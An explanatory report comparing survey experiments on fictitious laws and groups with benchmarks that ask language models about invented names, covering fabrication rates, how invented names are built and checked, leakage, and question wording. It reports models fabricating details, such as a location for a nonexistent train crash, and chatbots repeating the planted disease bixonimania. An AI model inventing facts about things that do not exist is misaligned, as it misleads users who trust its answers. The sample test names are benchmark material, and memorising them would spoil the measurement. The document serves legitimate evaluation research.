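# What fictitious-issue survey experiments teach about testing language models with nonexistent entities

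## Opinions about laws that do not exist, and the same test for language models

A fictitious issue is a law, policy, group or party that researchers invent and ask survey respondents about as if it were real. The 1975 Public Affairs Act is one of the best-known examples. In a study published in 1980, George Bishop and colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked a sample of people in the Cincinnati area about the act, and 33 percent took a side.

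Survey researchers have asked people about fictitious issues since the 1940s, mostly to find out how much of what an opinion poll records is real opinion. More recently, computer scientists have begun to test language models in nearly the same way. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing, so it can answer questions in ordinary language. The researchers make up a disease, a film festival or a train crash, ask a model about it, and check whether the reply contains details. Survey researchers spent much of the preceding decades arguing about what such answers mean, so their experiments are a good place to begin.

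### The survey experiments

Eugene Hartley, a social psychologist, did the earliest of the well-known studies. In *Problems in Prejudice* (1946), he reported asking American college students how closely they would be willing to associate with members of many national, racial and religious groups. He had invented three of the groups, the Danireans, the Pireneans and the Wallonians. Tom W. Smith (1981), in *Nonattitudes*, a review for a panel of the National Academy of Sciences, summarizes such studies by saying that students frequently rated fictional persons or ethnic groups. But students are not representative of the general public, and someone already rating a long list of groups can rate one more with very little thought. Hartley's study is therefore good evidence that people will rate fictitious groups, but it doesn't reliably show how many would do so in an ordinary poll.

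In a study also published in 1980, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked a national sample of Americans about the Agricultural Trade Act and the Monetary Control Act, and 26 to 31 percent of respondents offered an opinion. Both acts were real legislation at the time, so the issues were obscure rather than fictitious, though almost no respondent can have heard of them. Schuman and Presser had to assume that the people who answered knew nothing of the acts, but a few, such as bankers, may have had a real view. Bishop and colleagues did not need this assumption because they had invented their act. Sturgis and Smith (2010), in *Fictitious issues revisited*, prefer invented laws for this reason, but add that the respondent's experience is much the same either way.

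Both American teams ran split-ballot experiments, in which random parts of the sample get different versions of the same question. Because the assignment is random, a large difference between the answers must come from the wording. In each study, one version explicitly offered respondents the chance to say that they had no opinion, which survey researchers call a filter. The share of substantive answers was 26 to 33 percent without the filter and about one in ten with it. A substantive answer takes a side or supplies some content, as opposed to "don't know" or "I have not heard of it".

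Sturgis and Smith ran the test in Britain, in what they believed was the first such study of a general population outside the United States. Their questions opened a face-to-face survey that the polling company Ipsos MORI ran in August 2006. The company drew 210 parliamentary constituencies at random within regions, then one ward at random from each. It selected ten people in each ward so that the sample would match the population in age, sex, housing tenure and working status. The sample covers the country well, although the individuals were not chosen at random.

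About half the respondents heard that Parliament was considering the Monetary Control Bill, and the rest heard the same about the Agricultural Trade Bill. The names come from Schuman and Presser's two acts, but Parliament was considering no such bills, so both issues were fictitious in Britain. The interviewer then asked to what extent the respondent supported or opposed the bill and showed a card with five answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with "neither support nor oppose" in the middle. The card did not list "don't know", but interviewers recorded that answer when people volunteered it.

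Fifteen percent of the British respondents took a side on the Monetary Control Bill and 11 percent on the Agricultural Trade Bill, well below the American rates. Sturgis and Smith think the rates more likely differed because the British survey offered a middle option, which neither American study did, than because Americans are more willing to give opinions on things they know little about. Between a fifth and a quarter of the British respondents chose the middle option, and many of them may have done so to express uncertainty without admitting that they had never heard of the bill. If everyone who chose it is counted as having answered, the total for each bill is roughly a third or slightly more, close to the American results.

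That sum is only suggestive, because a person who "neither supports nor opposes" a bill may not know about it, may not care or may be torn. It is more certain that the rate of answers to a fictitious question depends on which answers the researchers allowed, so anyone who quotes the rate should also quote the options.

The study also misled respondents, and Sturgis and Smith chose to correct only some of them afterwards. Interviewers told people who had not heard of the bill, or who had said "don't know", that it did not exist, but they did not tell those who had taken a side. The researchers thought people would be embarrassed to learn that they had just given a view on an imaginary bill, and judged it kinder to let them go on believing it was real.

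### The Metallic Metals Act

The best-known fictitious law, the Metallic Metals Act, is poorly documented. In 1947 Sam Gill published a survey in *Tide* magazine about the act, which he had made up. Stanley Payne retold the story in 1951, reporting that 70 percent of the public had given a substantive answer. Later writers usually rely on one of these two accounts.

Accounts of the survey disagree. According to io9's *The Metallic Metals Act Shows People Always Bluffed About Politics*, about 70 percent of respondents expressed an opinion. More than half favored leaving the matter to the states, and only about 4 percent said the act had no value at all. In another retelling, 60 percent expressed an opinion, and most of them favored the act. io9 also points out that Gill never explained how he chose his respondents, how many there were, or how hard the interviewers pushed them to pick an answer.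 We therefore cannot calculate a margin of error or tell how much of the 70 percent was due to pushing.

Schuman and Presser judged Payne's reference to be apocryphal. The survey may have existed, since Smith still lists Gill's article among the studies of fictitious questions, but their judgment seems fair about the number Payne reported. The two documented American studies of 1980 found less than half as many people willing to answer as Payne had reported, and an estimate of how common the behavior is should start from those studies.

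### Why political scientists cared

A poll on an imaginary law became important because of an argument about real ones. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, Converse (1964) analyzed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions about every two years over a four-year period. On a typical question, only about 65% took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Converse had no such repeated interviews with politicians, but he guessed from roll-call votes that 90% of members of Congress would have stayed on the same side.

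Converse concluded that large parts of the electorate have no meaningful beliefs even about issues that political elites have fought over for years, and he modeled these people's answers as random. The most extreme case was a question about whether the government should leave things like housing and electric power to private business. He estimated that fewer than 20 percent of the electorate had formed an opinion on that question.

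Converse called the others' answers "nonattitudes". He used the word somewhat loosely. Smith collects descriptions from his work that range from "no belief at all" to "very ad hoc feelings". In this report, a nonattitude is an answer to an opinion question from someone who had no opinion on the matter before the interviewer asked. This includes sincere views formed on the spot. A pseudo-opinion is a nonattitude about a fictitious issue.

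If nonattitudes are common, polls are a doubtful link between citizens and government. A newspaper may report that 60 percent support a policy when many of those people had not thought about it before the poll. Sturgis and Smith describe the worry that surveys to some extent create the public opinion they are supposed to reveal.

Converse's evidence was indirect, however, and several political scientists disputed it. Christopher Achen reanalyzed the same interviews in 1975 and attributed most of the inconsistency to the questions. A person with a stable view on foreign aid may agree with a vague statement about it one year and disagree two years later, because the statement fits the view badly. Smith reviewed the dispute and thought that both sides distinguished too sharply between having an attitude and not having one, and that there is more of a continuum.

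Such a dispute is hard to settle with real issues alone, because nobody can check whether a respondent had an opinion on foreign aid before the interview. But no one can have held a view of the 1975 Public Affairs Act, which is fictitious, so researchers can classify every substantive answer about it as a nonattitude without repeated interviews or a statistical model.

Asking about an invented act does not measure how many people have nonattitudes about foreign aid. That requires questions about real issues, where there is at least some evidence that people give opinions on things they know little about. Smith cites a 1956 study of adults in Champaign-Urbana, Illinois, in which between 14 and 47 percent of those who could not define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. Some of these opinions may not be nonattitudes, since a person can oppose something in principle while knowing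 few of the facts. But the figures make it unlikely that people express nonattitudes only when the issue is invented.

### Asking a language model about an invented name

For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) wrote a program that splits real names and recombines the pieces. It produced more than 60,000 invented items, which are names of nonexistent things that researchers use to test people or models. Jung and Gonen then asked language models about these items, including where the "Delta Air train crash" had taken place.

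Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, answered that the crash was also called the North Tarrytown train disaster and had occurred in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B first replied that this was not a widely known aviation incident, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen 3 8B replied that there did not appear to be a well-documented event of that name, then mentioned a Delta plane that had briefly stayed on the ground in 2017 because of a train derailment near the Atlanta airport.

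Gemma's reply is a fabrication, meaning content that a respondent or model supplies about an invented item as if it were real. Papers on language models more often use "hallucination", a broader term for any fluent statement without factual support. The opposite of a fabrication is an abstention, in which the model declines to supply the content, for example by saying that it does not know the item. Jung and Gonen use the term broadly, counting a reply as an abstention if the model expresses uncertainty, reports a lack of knowledge, points out a problem in the question, asks for more context, or answers a revised question instead.

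Qwen's first sentence is an abstention under any of these descriptions. Its remark about Atlanta concerns another event and would need a separate check. Mistral's reply is harder to classify because it begins cautiously but then describes an incident with an exact date and an airport.

The six models that Jung and Gonen ran on the whole collection of names differed widely. Averaged over four kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B replied without abstaining 7.3 percent of the time, and Gemma 3 12B did so 73.3 percent of the time. All six are small models that anyone can download, and they are far behind the best models available at the end of 2026, so these rates should not be used as estimates for current leading models. They do show that language models have no single rate, just as surveys have none.

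The 73 percent and the 33 percent from Cincinnati also measure different things, so they don't show that the model is twice as bad as the public. Bishop and colleagues asked many people about one act and reported a share of people. Jung and Gonen's figure is a share of questions, because they asked each model about tens of thousands of names. A survey could produce 33 percent because a third of the population will answer anything, or because everybody answers a third of such questions. Asking each person only one question cannot distinguish these two cases. The model's rate describes how a single respondent behaves across many names.

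Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often one is right. If a well-calibrated model gives 80 percent confidence to each of a thousand answers, about 800 of them will be correct. No location for the Delta Air train crash is correct, so a well-calibrated model would give almost no confidence to any town it might name. Gemma's reply sounds certain, but it included no confidence figure, and a confident tone is not a measurement of confidence. One fabrication of this kind is a reason to investigate a model's calibration, but it is not enough to establish how good or bad that calibration is.

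### What the empty name is for

Checking what a language model writes about a real subject is laborious because someone has to know the truth. For rare diseases or obscure points of law, there may be no verified set of answers large enough for a test. Asking about an invented item removes the need for verified answers because, as Jung and Gonen write, "providing any information about a non-existent concept is hallucination by definition".

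Survey researchers faced a different problem, because they could not see whether a respondent held an opinion before the interview, but they also got around it by asking about things that do not exist. When a name refers to nothing real, the researcher knows in advance that any content the respondent supplies is unfounded. Both tests use invented names for this reason, and both work only if those names really do refer to nothing.

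However, "unfounded" means something slightly different in the two cases. Naming a town for a crash that never happened is stating a falsehood, while opposing a law that does not exist is odd but gets no fact wrong. Smith imagines a staunch conservative who opposes raising the minimum wage without knowing what it is, having gathered only that it is a "socialist" program or that an increase means more government. He thinks it may be fair to credit this person with an attitude towards government or spending, though not towards the minimum wage. Many respondents to fictitious issues seem to be in a similar position. They guess what the name refers to and answer accordingly, so the answer may reflect real opinions about taxes or farming. A model asked for a place and a date can't draw them from general principles in this way.

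A fairer human comparison for the question about the train crash would therefore be a question of fact. Smith reports from a number of studies that people say "don't know" much more often to knowledge questions than to opinion questions. Someone who says they oppose the Monetary Control Bill might well decline to say what year Parliament first debated it. So the rates from the opinion surveys, a third in America and an eighth in Britain, probably overstate how many people would invent a fact about the same laws.

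Both groups of researchers use invented things to learn about real ones. Sturgis and Smith argue that a question about a nonexistent bill puts people in the same position as a question about a real policy they know nothing about. They infer that polls on remote areas of policy contain many answers of the same quality. Jung and Gonen similarly claim that invented names can stand in for rare real names when testing models. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and name type, they found that abstention rates on invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those on rare real names, but only 0.322 with those on common real names.

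This is decent evidence that models treat unknown and barely known things alike. It is weaker evidence about errors, because a model that answers a question about a rare disease may be right, which is impossible when the disease is invented.

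## Building an invented name and checking that nothing bears it

A researcher who wants to ask about something unknown can either choose something real but obscure or make something up. A few respondents may know an obscure real law, such as one of the two acts Schuman and Presser used, but none can know an invented one.

Asking about an invented bill deceives respondents, but Sturgis and Smith argue that the scientific advantage justifies the deception, which is only slightly greater than in ordinary polls. Pollsters regularly ask the public about obscure areas of science and technology, although they know that most people have never heard of them, and the profession does not regard this as unethical. A question about an obscure real bill also hides its true purpose, and it probably confuses about as many people as a question about an imaginary one.

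The case for inventing a name is stronger with language models than with survey respondents. A researcher can reasonably assume that almost nobody in a national sample has heard of the Agricultural Trade Act, but a language model is trained on trillions of words, which may include the text of the act.

Making up a name does not guarantee that nothing bears it. The Monetary Control Bill in the British question shared its name with a real American act, and was fictitious only because the question placed it before Parliament. Hartley's invented "Wallonians" closely resembles "Walloons", the name of the French-speaking people of southern Belgium, so some of his students may have been rating actual Belgians. A survey researcher can catch such problems by thinking about each name when there are only two or three, but checking tens of thousands requires a procedure.

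### How PhantomBench makes and checks its names

Jung and Gonen built the more than 60,000 invented items in PhantomBench from 17 collections of real names, which included medical, scientific and legal terms and the names of events, places and creative works. Their program treats "terms", such as *nuclear chemistry*, differently from "entities", which are names of one particular thing, such as a conference or a battle.

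To make a term, the program first builds new words by cutting real ones at common prefixes and suffixes, then joining the front of one to the back of another. For example, *enteric* and *macromolecule* give *entermolecule*. It then takes a real term of up to four words and replaces the first or last half with words from a pool of real and new ones, so *nuclear chemistry* becomes *entermolecule chemistry*. Because the pool includes real words, some invented terms, such as *levamisole dermatitis*, consist entirely of real words.

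Entity names usually combine a part that many names share with a more particular part, such as "Geneva" in "Geneva International Music Competition". The program separates the two by counting how often short word sequences occur within each category. Frequent sequences become patterns, such as "Methods in" for conferences and "Battle for" for historical events. Less frequent words and phrases fill these patterns, producing names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human" and "Battle for Wagner".

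The program then searches for each new name in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopedia text. The search is case-sensitive, so the program tries four versions of each name: as generated, all in capitals, with each word capitalized, and all in lowercase. It discards the name if any version has even one exact match.

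The names that pass the check go into question templates, which ask whether the thing exists, what it means, or when or where it happened. Some terms also get questions about the word's origin, its uses and its relation to other ideas. Another language model then judges whether each reply is an abstention. Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six on every name and the rest on subsets of about a thousand names.

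Two fluent English speakers also rated a sample of the generated names and a sample of rare real ones from 1 to 5 for plausibility (whether a name looked realistic and well formed) and specificity (whether it seemed to refer to something definite). Generated entities averaged 2.64 for specificity and rare real entities 3.62, a statistically significant difference. Generated entities also scored lower for plausibility, 3.71 against 4.29, but with so few names this difference was not significant. For terms, neither difference was significant, but this is weak evidence that the generated terms were plausible, because the two raters agreed on the plausibility of terms hardly more often than they would have by chance.

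The invented names are vague, which complicates any comparison with real names. A model may respond to a vague name with a request for more context because the name doesn't make clear which thing the user means, and Jung and Gonen count such a reply as an abstention. A model could therefore seem good at recognizing invented entities when it was only reacting to vagueness.

### Checking against registries and search engines

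A corpus search can show only that nobody in the corpus wrote the name in that form. Some kinds of things have official lists, which allow a more direct check. *HalluLens* (2025) swapped words between the names of real animals, plants and bacteria, and kept only combinations missing from ITIS, a taxonomic database with more than 145,000 records. One of the resulting animals was *Penapis lusitanica*. The paper did the same with medicines, using a list of 250,000 drugs. For *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, Münch, Safaei and colleagues made up 200 names for bacteria and checked them against the registries that microbiologists use.

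These lists have gaps. Biologists have described well over a million species, so a swapped name missing from ITIS could still belong to a real beetle. A registry also covers only its own field. The names from Münch and colleagues include pairs of plain English words such as "Silver Pine", which is not the name of any bacterium but is a common name for a New Zealand tree. Unless the question makes clear that it is about bacteria, a model that describes the tree has made no mistake.

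No complete list exists for businesses, events or products. For these, *HalluLens* used language models to brainstorm names, then searched the web for each one. Models often recognized their own inventions, so it used three models in rotation, with two proposing names and the third combining them. One result was a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse. An arts center in Chester, England, has the same name, so the name refers to nothing real only if the question mentions Hong Kong.

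How researchers make the names can greatly affect the results. All 13 models in HalluLens treated the swapped species and drug names as real more often than the brainstormed businesses, events and products. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, did so for 66 percent of the swapped names and 19 percent of the brainstormed ones. The two groups differ in subject as well as construction, so swapping may not explain the whole gap. But anyone who quotes a false-alarm rate, the share of invented items that a respondent or model treats as real, should explain how the names were made.

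Münch and colleagues invented 200 bacterial names, 50 by each of four methods. They paired English words, paired Latin words, joined a real genus to an invented species, as in *Escherichia phantasmus*, and joined an invented genus to a real species name, as in *Pseudobacterium coli*. This lets them compare obviously silly names with ones that might fool a microbiologist. The names with a real genus are harder to score, though, because a model can say many true things about *Escherichia* in general before it gets to the invented species.

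### How an invented name can fail

A name with no exact matches may still belong to something real. The corpus may not mention the thing, or people may usually write its name differently. PhantomBench's natural disasters include the "Ava Tropical depression". Few people would put the words in that order, but a cyclone named Ava struck Madagascar in January 2018. A model that describes this cyclone is giving accurate information, but the judge might well count the reply as a fabrication.

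Other invented names are given to real things after the check. Dolma's text ends in 2023, and people keep naming new storms, drugs, products and laws. A model trained on more recent text may correctly describe something that the corpus could not contain, and the test would mark that answer wrong. This problem gets worse as a list of names ages.

An invented name can also look like a mistaken version of a real one. In 1863, during the American Civil War, Union troops twice attacked Fort Wagner in South Carolina, so "Battle for Wagner" looks like a loose name for one of those battles. If a model replies that the user may be thinking of Fort Wagner and describes that battle instead, Jung and Gonen count the reply as an abstention. If a model describes the same battle without mentioning that it corrected the name, the reply probably wouldn't count as one, although it shows the same knowledge.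 Researchers can reduce this problem by also searching for near spellings and reordered versions, and by discarding any name that a knowledgeable reader would correct to something real.

Some phrases are too generic to be names, such as Jung and Gonen's example, "purple vegetable". An eggplant is a purple vegetable, so a model that describes one has not fabricated anything. The same fault can be harder to notice in medical terms. Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, so a doctor could write "levamisole dermatitis" about an actual patient, even if it is not the established name of a disease.

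A novel or film may also have used the name. A corpus search removes most of the well-known cases, because people often write about fiction, but researchers who think up names by hand need to check for fictional uses. The Tyrell Corporation, for example, does not exist, but it appears in the film *Blade Runner*, so a model that names its founder may be recalling the film correctly.

### Real, fictional and made-up names

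Training a model on documents that present an invented thing as real can install the intended belief, but it can also make the model more likely to believe in other invented things. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) studied this side effect in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*. To measure it, they needed names whose status they already knew, and they treated fiction and pure invention as separate categories.

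Their final list has 50 real names, 49 fictional ones and 47 made-up ones, spread over people, AI systems, companies, places and objects. Among the objects, the Treaty of Versailles is real, Excalibur is fictional and the Treaty of Vellmoor is made up. For each name, the researchers gave the model unfinished text such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is", compared the probabilities of the two possible endings, and averaged the result over several wordings.

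A model can reject a fictional name because it has learned the story the name comes from. An invented name such as the Treaty of Vellmoor comes from no story, so the model has to reject it because it has learned nothing about it or because the name looks odd. One kind of name may therefore be harder to reject than the other. Before any extra training, Llama-3.3-70B gave a sample of invented names an average probability of about 21 percent of being real, compared with 8 percent for fictional names. Qwen3-14B gave both kinds about 6 percent. A test that mixed the two would make Llama look more skeptical of invented names than it is.

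Nutter and colleagues also removed names that an unmodified model misjudged. Real names had to receive an average probability above 50 percent, and fictional and made-up names had to fall below it. All 156 candidates passed with Qwen3-14B. Five failed with Llama-3.3-70B, four of them made-up names.

Removing the names that Llama misjudged made sense for these researchers, who wanted a clean starting point from which to measure change. It would spoil an attempt to measure how often models believe in things that do not exist. By the researchers' standard, Llama misjudged four of the 51 made-up candidates, or about 8 percent. Once those four are removed, its error rate on the remaining 47 is zero by construction. The removed names may also be the most convincing ones, which would make the list too easy for other models. A survey researcher who dropped every fictitious bill on which people took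 sides would similarly underestimate how often the public gives opinions on bills that do not exist. Researchers who want an error rate should therefore remove names that turn out to exist and keep those that fool the model.

### Names that have appeared in print

The famous survey items are poor tests for language models because many books, articles and web pages explain that researchers made up the Public Affairs Act and the Metallic Metals Act. A model that calls the Public Affairs Act fictitious may be drawing on accounts of the Cincinnati experiment in its training data. Its correct reply would then not show how it handles a name absent from that data. PhantomBench's corpus search would probably reject both acts, since any match disqualifies a name, even a sentence explaining that the name is invented.

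Newer invented names can also leak into training data. Nutter and colleagues printed their whole list, with the Treaty of Vellmoor under the heading "Made-up entities", and future models may learn from it. The HalluLens researchers try to avoid this by generating new questions for each evaluation. Jung and Gonen offer their program so that others can make new names when the old ones have leaked. But two evaluations then no longer use identical questions, so researchers have to show that the results stay stable from one batch of names to the next.

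Sometimes people start to take a published invention for a real thing. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, made up an eye condition, bixonimania, and mentioned it in a few blog posts and preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). As she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she left plenty of clues, including a nonexistent university for the authors and a statement that the entire paper was made up. Chatbots still began to suggest bixonimania to users with sore eyes, usually after ruling out more common conditions. A peer-reviewed article then cited it as an emerging condition.

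The interview with Scientific American does not include a count of how often chatbots did this or establish whether they had learned the name in training or found the posts through a live search. In either case, a chatbot that describes bixonimania is repeating a false source, which is a different fault from inventing details about a name that no source mentions. The name may also be unsuitable now because later models may reject it simply because press coverage has exposed the hoax, as in Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*.

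### What web search changes

Researchers can use web search to check names against recent pages. Nutter and colleagues searched for every made-up name on their list and found no matches. Jung and Gonen suggest the same approach for researchers who have only a few names and cannot store a huge corpus. Someone still has to check the results, because search engines often return pages about similar names.

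Letting the model search changes what the test measures. Jung and Gonen note that the consumer versions of Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude look things up before answering, and that this often helps them abstain on invented names, probably because the search finds no matches. The test then measures how well a model handles an empty page of results, and no longer isolates whether it can recognize the limits of what it learned in training. A model without search is also closer to Sturgis and Smith's respondents, who had to answer an interviewer on the spot. Both versions are useful, but researchers need to state which one they ran.

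Jung and Gonen argue that search does not solve the underlying problem. A search for a rare real name may return a few pages, and the model may still fabricate the rest. In languages other than English, a search may find too little about real things, so the model abstains when it should answer. Some organizations in health care or national security cannot let a model search at all, for privacy or safety reasons. Search also creates a new risk, because a planted article like those about bixonimania can influence answers as soon as a search engine lists it, even if no model has trained on it.

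### An invented law and two real ones

An invented item is more informative alongside real items that resemble it. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model will supply a date for a law that does not exist. The researcher could use two real laws for comparison, the well-known Federal Reserve Act, which created the US central bank, and the much less familiar Federal Seed Act, which regulates the labeling of agricultural seed. The invented law then needs a name that follows the same pattern.

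"Federal Safety Act" would be too generic because it could describe dozens of laws. "Federal Twine Act" is more specific, but it is one letter away from "Federal Wine Act", and a model might reasonably interpret it as a typing error. "Federal Lantern Act" avoids both problems. The researcher would still have to search federal statutes and the records of bills Congress never passed, since even an unpassed bill with that title would make the name real. The search should also cover state laws, novels and recent news.

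All three names then go into the same question: "In what year did Congress pass the Federal ___ Act?" The names must not include a year, because a question about the "1975 Public Affairs Act", for example, would contain its own answer.

| Law | Status | Correct reply |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Act | Real and well known | 1913 |
| Federal Seed Act | Real and little known | 1939 |
| Federal Lantern Act | Invented, if the searches find nothing | No year; the model should say that it does not know the law or that it may not exist |

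If the model gives the right year for the Federal Reserve Act, it can handle this kind of question. A year for the Federal Seed Act may be right or wrong, and a model that abstains there may simply not know the year. Any year for the invented Federal Lantern Act is a fabrication. A model that abstains on all three has shown a general reluctance to answer, so its abstentions don't show that it can recognize invented laws.

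However, the Federal Seed Act may not be obscure enough. Jung and Gonen call a name rare if it appears no more than 15 times in Dolma and common if it appears at least 500 times. They found no rare legal terms in their source list. The Federal Seed Act almost certainly wouldn't count as rare either, because government documents and legal databases mention it too often, even though most Americans have never heard of it. Researchers should therefore choose the rare law by counting how often its name occurs rather than relying on their own sense of what is obscure. They may have to use minor local laws, whose names are harder to match.

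A single set of three laws also proves little, because the model may react to something peculiar about lanterns. The researcher needs many such sets, built on several naming patterns, and must invent the names before anyone sees the model's answers.

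## Question wording and the pressure to answer

The question "In what year did Congress pass the Federal Lantern Act?" implies that Congress passed it. For a respondent who has never heard of the act, giving a plausible year is easier than admitting ignorance and perhaps doubting the questioner. In surveys, many of the answers people give about fictitious issues result from how interviewers ask the question. Wording also has large effects on language models' answers, though the pressure on them to answer has a different origin.

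### The 1986 experiments

Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick (1986), in *Opinions on Fictitious Issues*, extended the earlier work on the Public Affairs Act to three fictitious issues, using a split-ballot experiment that they then repeated. A substantial number of people again offered opinions, and the researchers concluded that this was largely because of pressure to answer. They traced the pressure to how interviewers asked the questions and how they responded to "don't know".

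The printed question doesn't show how interviewers handle a "don't know", so this is easy to overlook. One interviewer may record the answer and move on, while another waits, repeats the question or asks which way the person leans. Two polls with identical wording could therefore produce different numbers of opinions on an invented law. Research on interviewers in general supports this. Some of the differences between their results probably come from how they probe, and training them to use a fixed set of probes reduces those differences a little.

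The experiment used three issues and was repeated, so the result is unlikely to have depended on one odd name or one unusual sample. But pressure explains only some of the answers. In the 1980 American studies, a minority took a side even with a filter. Some of them may still have felt pressure to answer, but others probably thought they knew what the act was.

Saying that respondents felt "pressure" to answer is an interpretation, because a split-ballot experiment can show that a change of wording changed the answers, but not what respondents were thinking. Hippler and Schwarz (1989) found in *'No Opinion'-Filters* that the more strongly researchers worded a no-opinion filter, the more respondents expected difficult questions to follow. A filter may therefore discourage some people from answering, as well as relieve others of an obligation to answer.

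### What a question takes for granted

A presupposition is something that a question or statement takes for granted. "When did Congress repeal the Federal Lantern Act?" presupposes that the act existed and that Congress repealed it. Denying a statement usually leaves its presuppositions in place. Someone who replies "Congress never repealed the Federal Lantern Act" rejects the repeal but still implies that the act exists. To avoid that implication, the respondent has to say explicitly that the act may not exist.

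Questions about fictitious issues differ in how much they take for granted. "Have you heard of the Public Affairs Act?" makes it easy for the respondent to say no, while "Do you favor or oppose it?" presupposes that the act exists. Faunalytics' *The Illusion Of Public Opinion*, a summary of Bishop's later book for animal advocates, describes a survey that asked whether people favored or opposed repealing a fictitious "1995 Social Security Reform Act". Between 22 and 25 percent offered an opinion. Asking about repeal implied that the act had already passed. The British interviewers in Sturgis and Smith's study went further and stated that Parliament was considering the fictitious bill they asked about.

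The surveys also differed in other ways, so the lower British rates don't show that a stronger presupposition makes people more careful. To isolate the effect of a presupposition, researchers have to change the wording and nothing else.

### The same invented names in different questions

PhantomBench allows this comparison for language models because Jung and Gonen put the same invented names into several kinds of question. An existence question, such as "Is there anything called 'X'?", does not assume that X is real, while questions about its meaning, date or place do. On the full collection, the six main models fabricated answers to 16.2 percent of existence questions and 33.4 percent of questions about meaning.

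The table shows the percentage of replies in which each of four models did not abstain, for a subset of invented terms and a subset of invented entities.

| Model | Kind of name | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | Terms | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| | Entities | 4.7 | 61.5 | 56.2 | 80.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Terms | 33.3 | 87.3 | 69.3 | 85.3 |
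| | Entities | 47.5 | 86.0 | 77.3 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Terms | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| | Entities | 7.4 | 7.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Terms | 2.8 | 35.0 | 2.3 | 15.8 |
| | Entities | 29.3 | 28.6 | 33.3 | 36.2 |

GPT-OSS 20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, shows the contrast most clearly. It treated only 4.1 percent of the invented terms as real when asked whether they existed, but it supplied a place for 72.7 percent of them when asked where they came from or happened. If the two sets of replies cover the same names, then for at least 68 percent of the names the model abstained on the existence question but still gave a place. In that case, its place answers can't all be due to a failure to recognize that something is wrong with the name.

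For both kinds of name, almost every model in the comparison did worse when asked what a name meant than when asked whether the thing existed. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model, on entities. It treated 29.3 percent of the invented entities as real when asked directly and explained 28.6 percent of them when asked what they meant. Presupposition is a poor explanation for these mistakes, because the existence question presupposes nothing. The names may be partly responsible, since some, like the "Ava Tropical depression", resemble the names of real events.

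Llama 3.1 8B's results show that presupposition is not enough to produce a fabrication either. A question about a term's date presupposes that the term exists just as much as a question about its meaning does, yet Llama almost never supplied a date. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions about dates and places restrict what counts as an answer. In their tests, models did worse on questions about why a term has its name, what its advantages are and what resembles it, all of which allow many plausible replies. A model can build a meaning for "pericline circuit" from the two words, but it can't work out a year from them. This explanation fits Llama well but not GPT-OSS, which did worst on questions about places.

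The scoring may also make Llama look more skeptical than it is. Jung and Gonen count a reply as an abstention even if the model treats the thing as real and says only that it has no recorded date. Such a reply still accepts the presupposition. Jung and Gonen found this kind of abstention mainly with common real names, so it probably doesn't account for most of Llama's low rate. A study of whether models challenge presuppositions would still need to count these replies separately.

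All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested newer ones in September 2026, using missing facts instead of invented names. The company, which runs a marketplace for AI agents, built 42 pairs of web pages. In each pair, one page contained a particular fact, such as a price or an author, and the other did not. Both contained a decoy, such as an old price or the name of a fact-checker. The company then asked models to fill in the fact, with and without an instruction that ended "Do not guess".

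A request for the author of a page presupposes that the page names one. Models filled in 70.7 percent of the missing facts without an instruction not to guess, and 20.2 percent with it. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 of 36 to 6. An empty field in a form resembles an interviewer waiting for an answer, and permission to leave it empty seems to matter a great deal. But the company ran each model only once per condition, and the decoys gave the models wrong answers to copy. Mistaking a fact-checker for the author is a misreading of the page rather than the invention of a person. The test shows that some models from late 2026 are still very sensitive to whether the user tells them not to guess.

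### The objection from ordinary conversation

Some psychologists think it is unfair to blame people for answering questions about fictitious issues. Their argument draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that conversation works because people assume others are cooperating. A listener expects what a speaker says to be relevant, clear and, as far as the speaker knows, true. An interviewer who asks about a Monetary Control Bill therefore gives the respondent good reason to believe one exists.

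Fritz Strack, Norbert Schwarz and Michaela Wänke tested this idea in an experiment published in 1991. They asked German students for their opinion of an "educational contribution" that did not exist. Students who had just been asked about the Swedish government's financial support for students liked the proposal more than those who had just been asked about US tuition fees. The students apparently assumed the two questions were related and used the first to work out whether they would receive the contribution or have to pay it. This was a sensible way to interpret an unclear question, and it followed the normal rules of conversation, which the researchers had broken by asking about a fictitious proposal.

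This is a good defense of survey respondents, particularly the British ones, and it applies to language models as well. Most people who ask where something happened are asking about a real event. A model that treated every unfamiliar name as suspect would be tiresome to use, and it would often be wrong, because many real things are too obscure or too recent for it to have learned about.

However, the defense works better for believing that something exists than for inventing facts about it. If a friend asks where the Delta Air train crash happened, a listener may reasonably assume there was one, but the question gives no reason to name North Tarrytown. Grice also expected cooperative speakers not to say things they lack adequate evidence for. Someone who follows his rules would answer "I don't know where that was", which accepts that the crash happened without inventing a location. Respondents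 to an opinion survey have a better excuse, because they can guess what a bill is and honestly oppose that.

The objection does show that one question cannot measure both whether a model can tell that a name is unknown to it and whether it says so when the user assumes otherwise. Survey researchers make a similar distinction. Schwarz and colleagues (1991) describe respondents as first forming a private judgment, or retrieving an earlier one, and then communicating it to the interviewer, which may require adjusting it to fit the answers on offer. A respondent could privately suspect that a bill is unfamiliar and still choose "tend to support" from a card.

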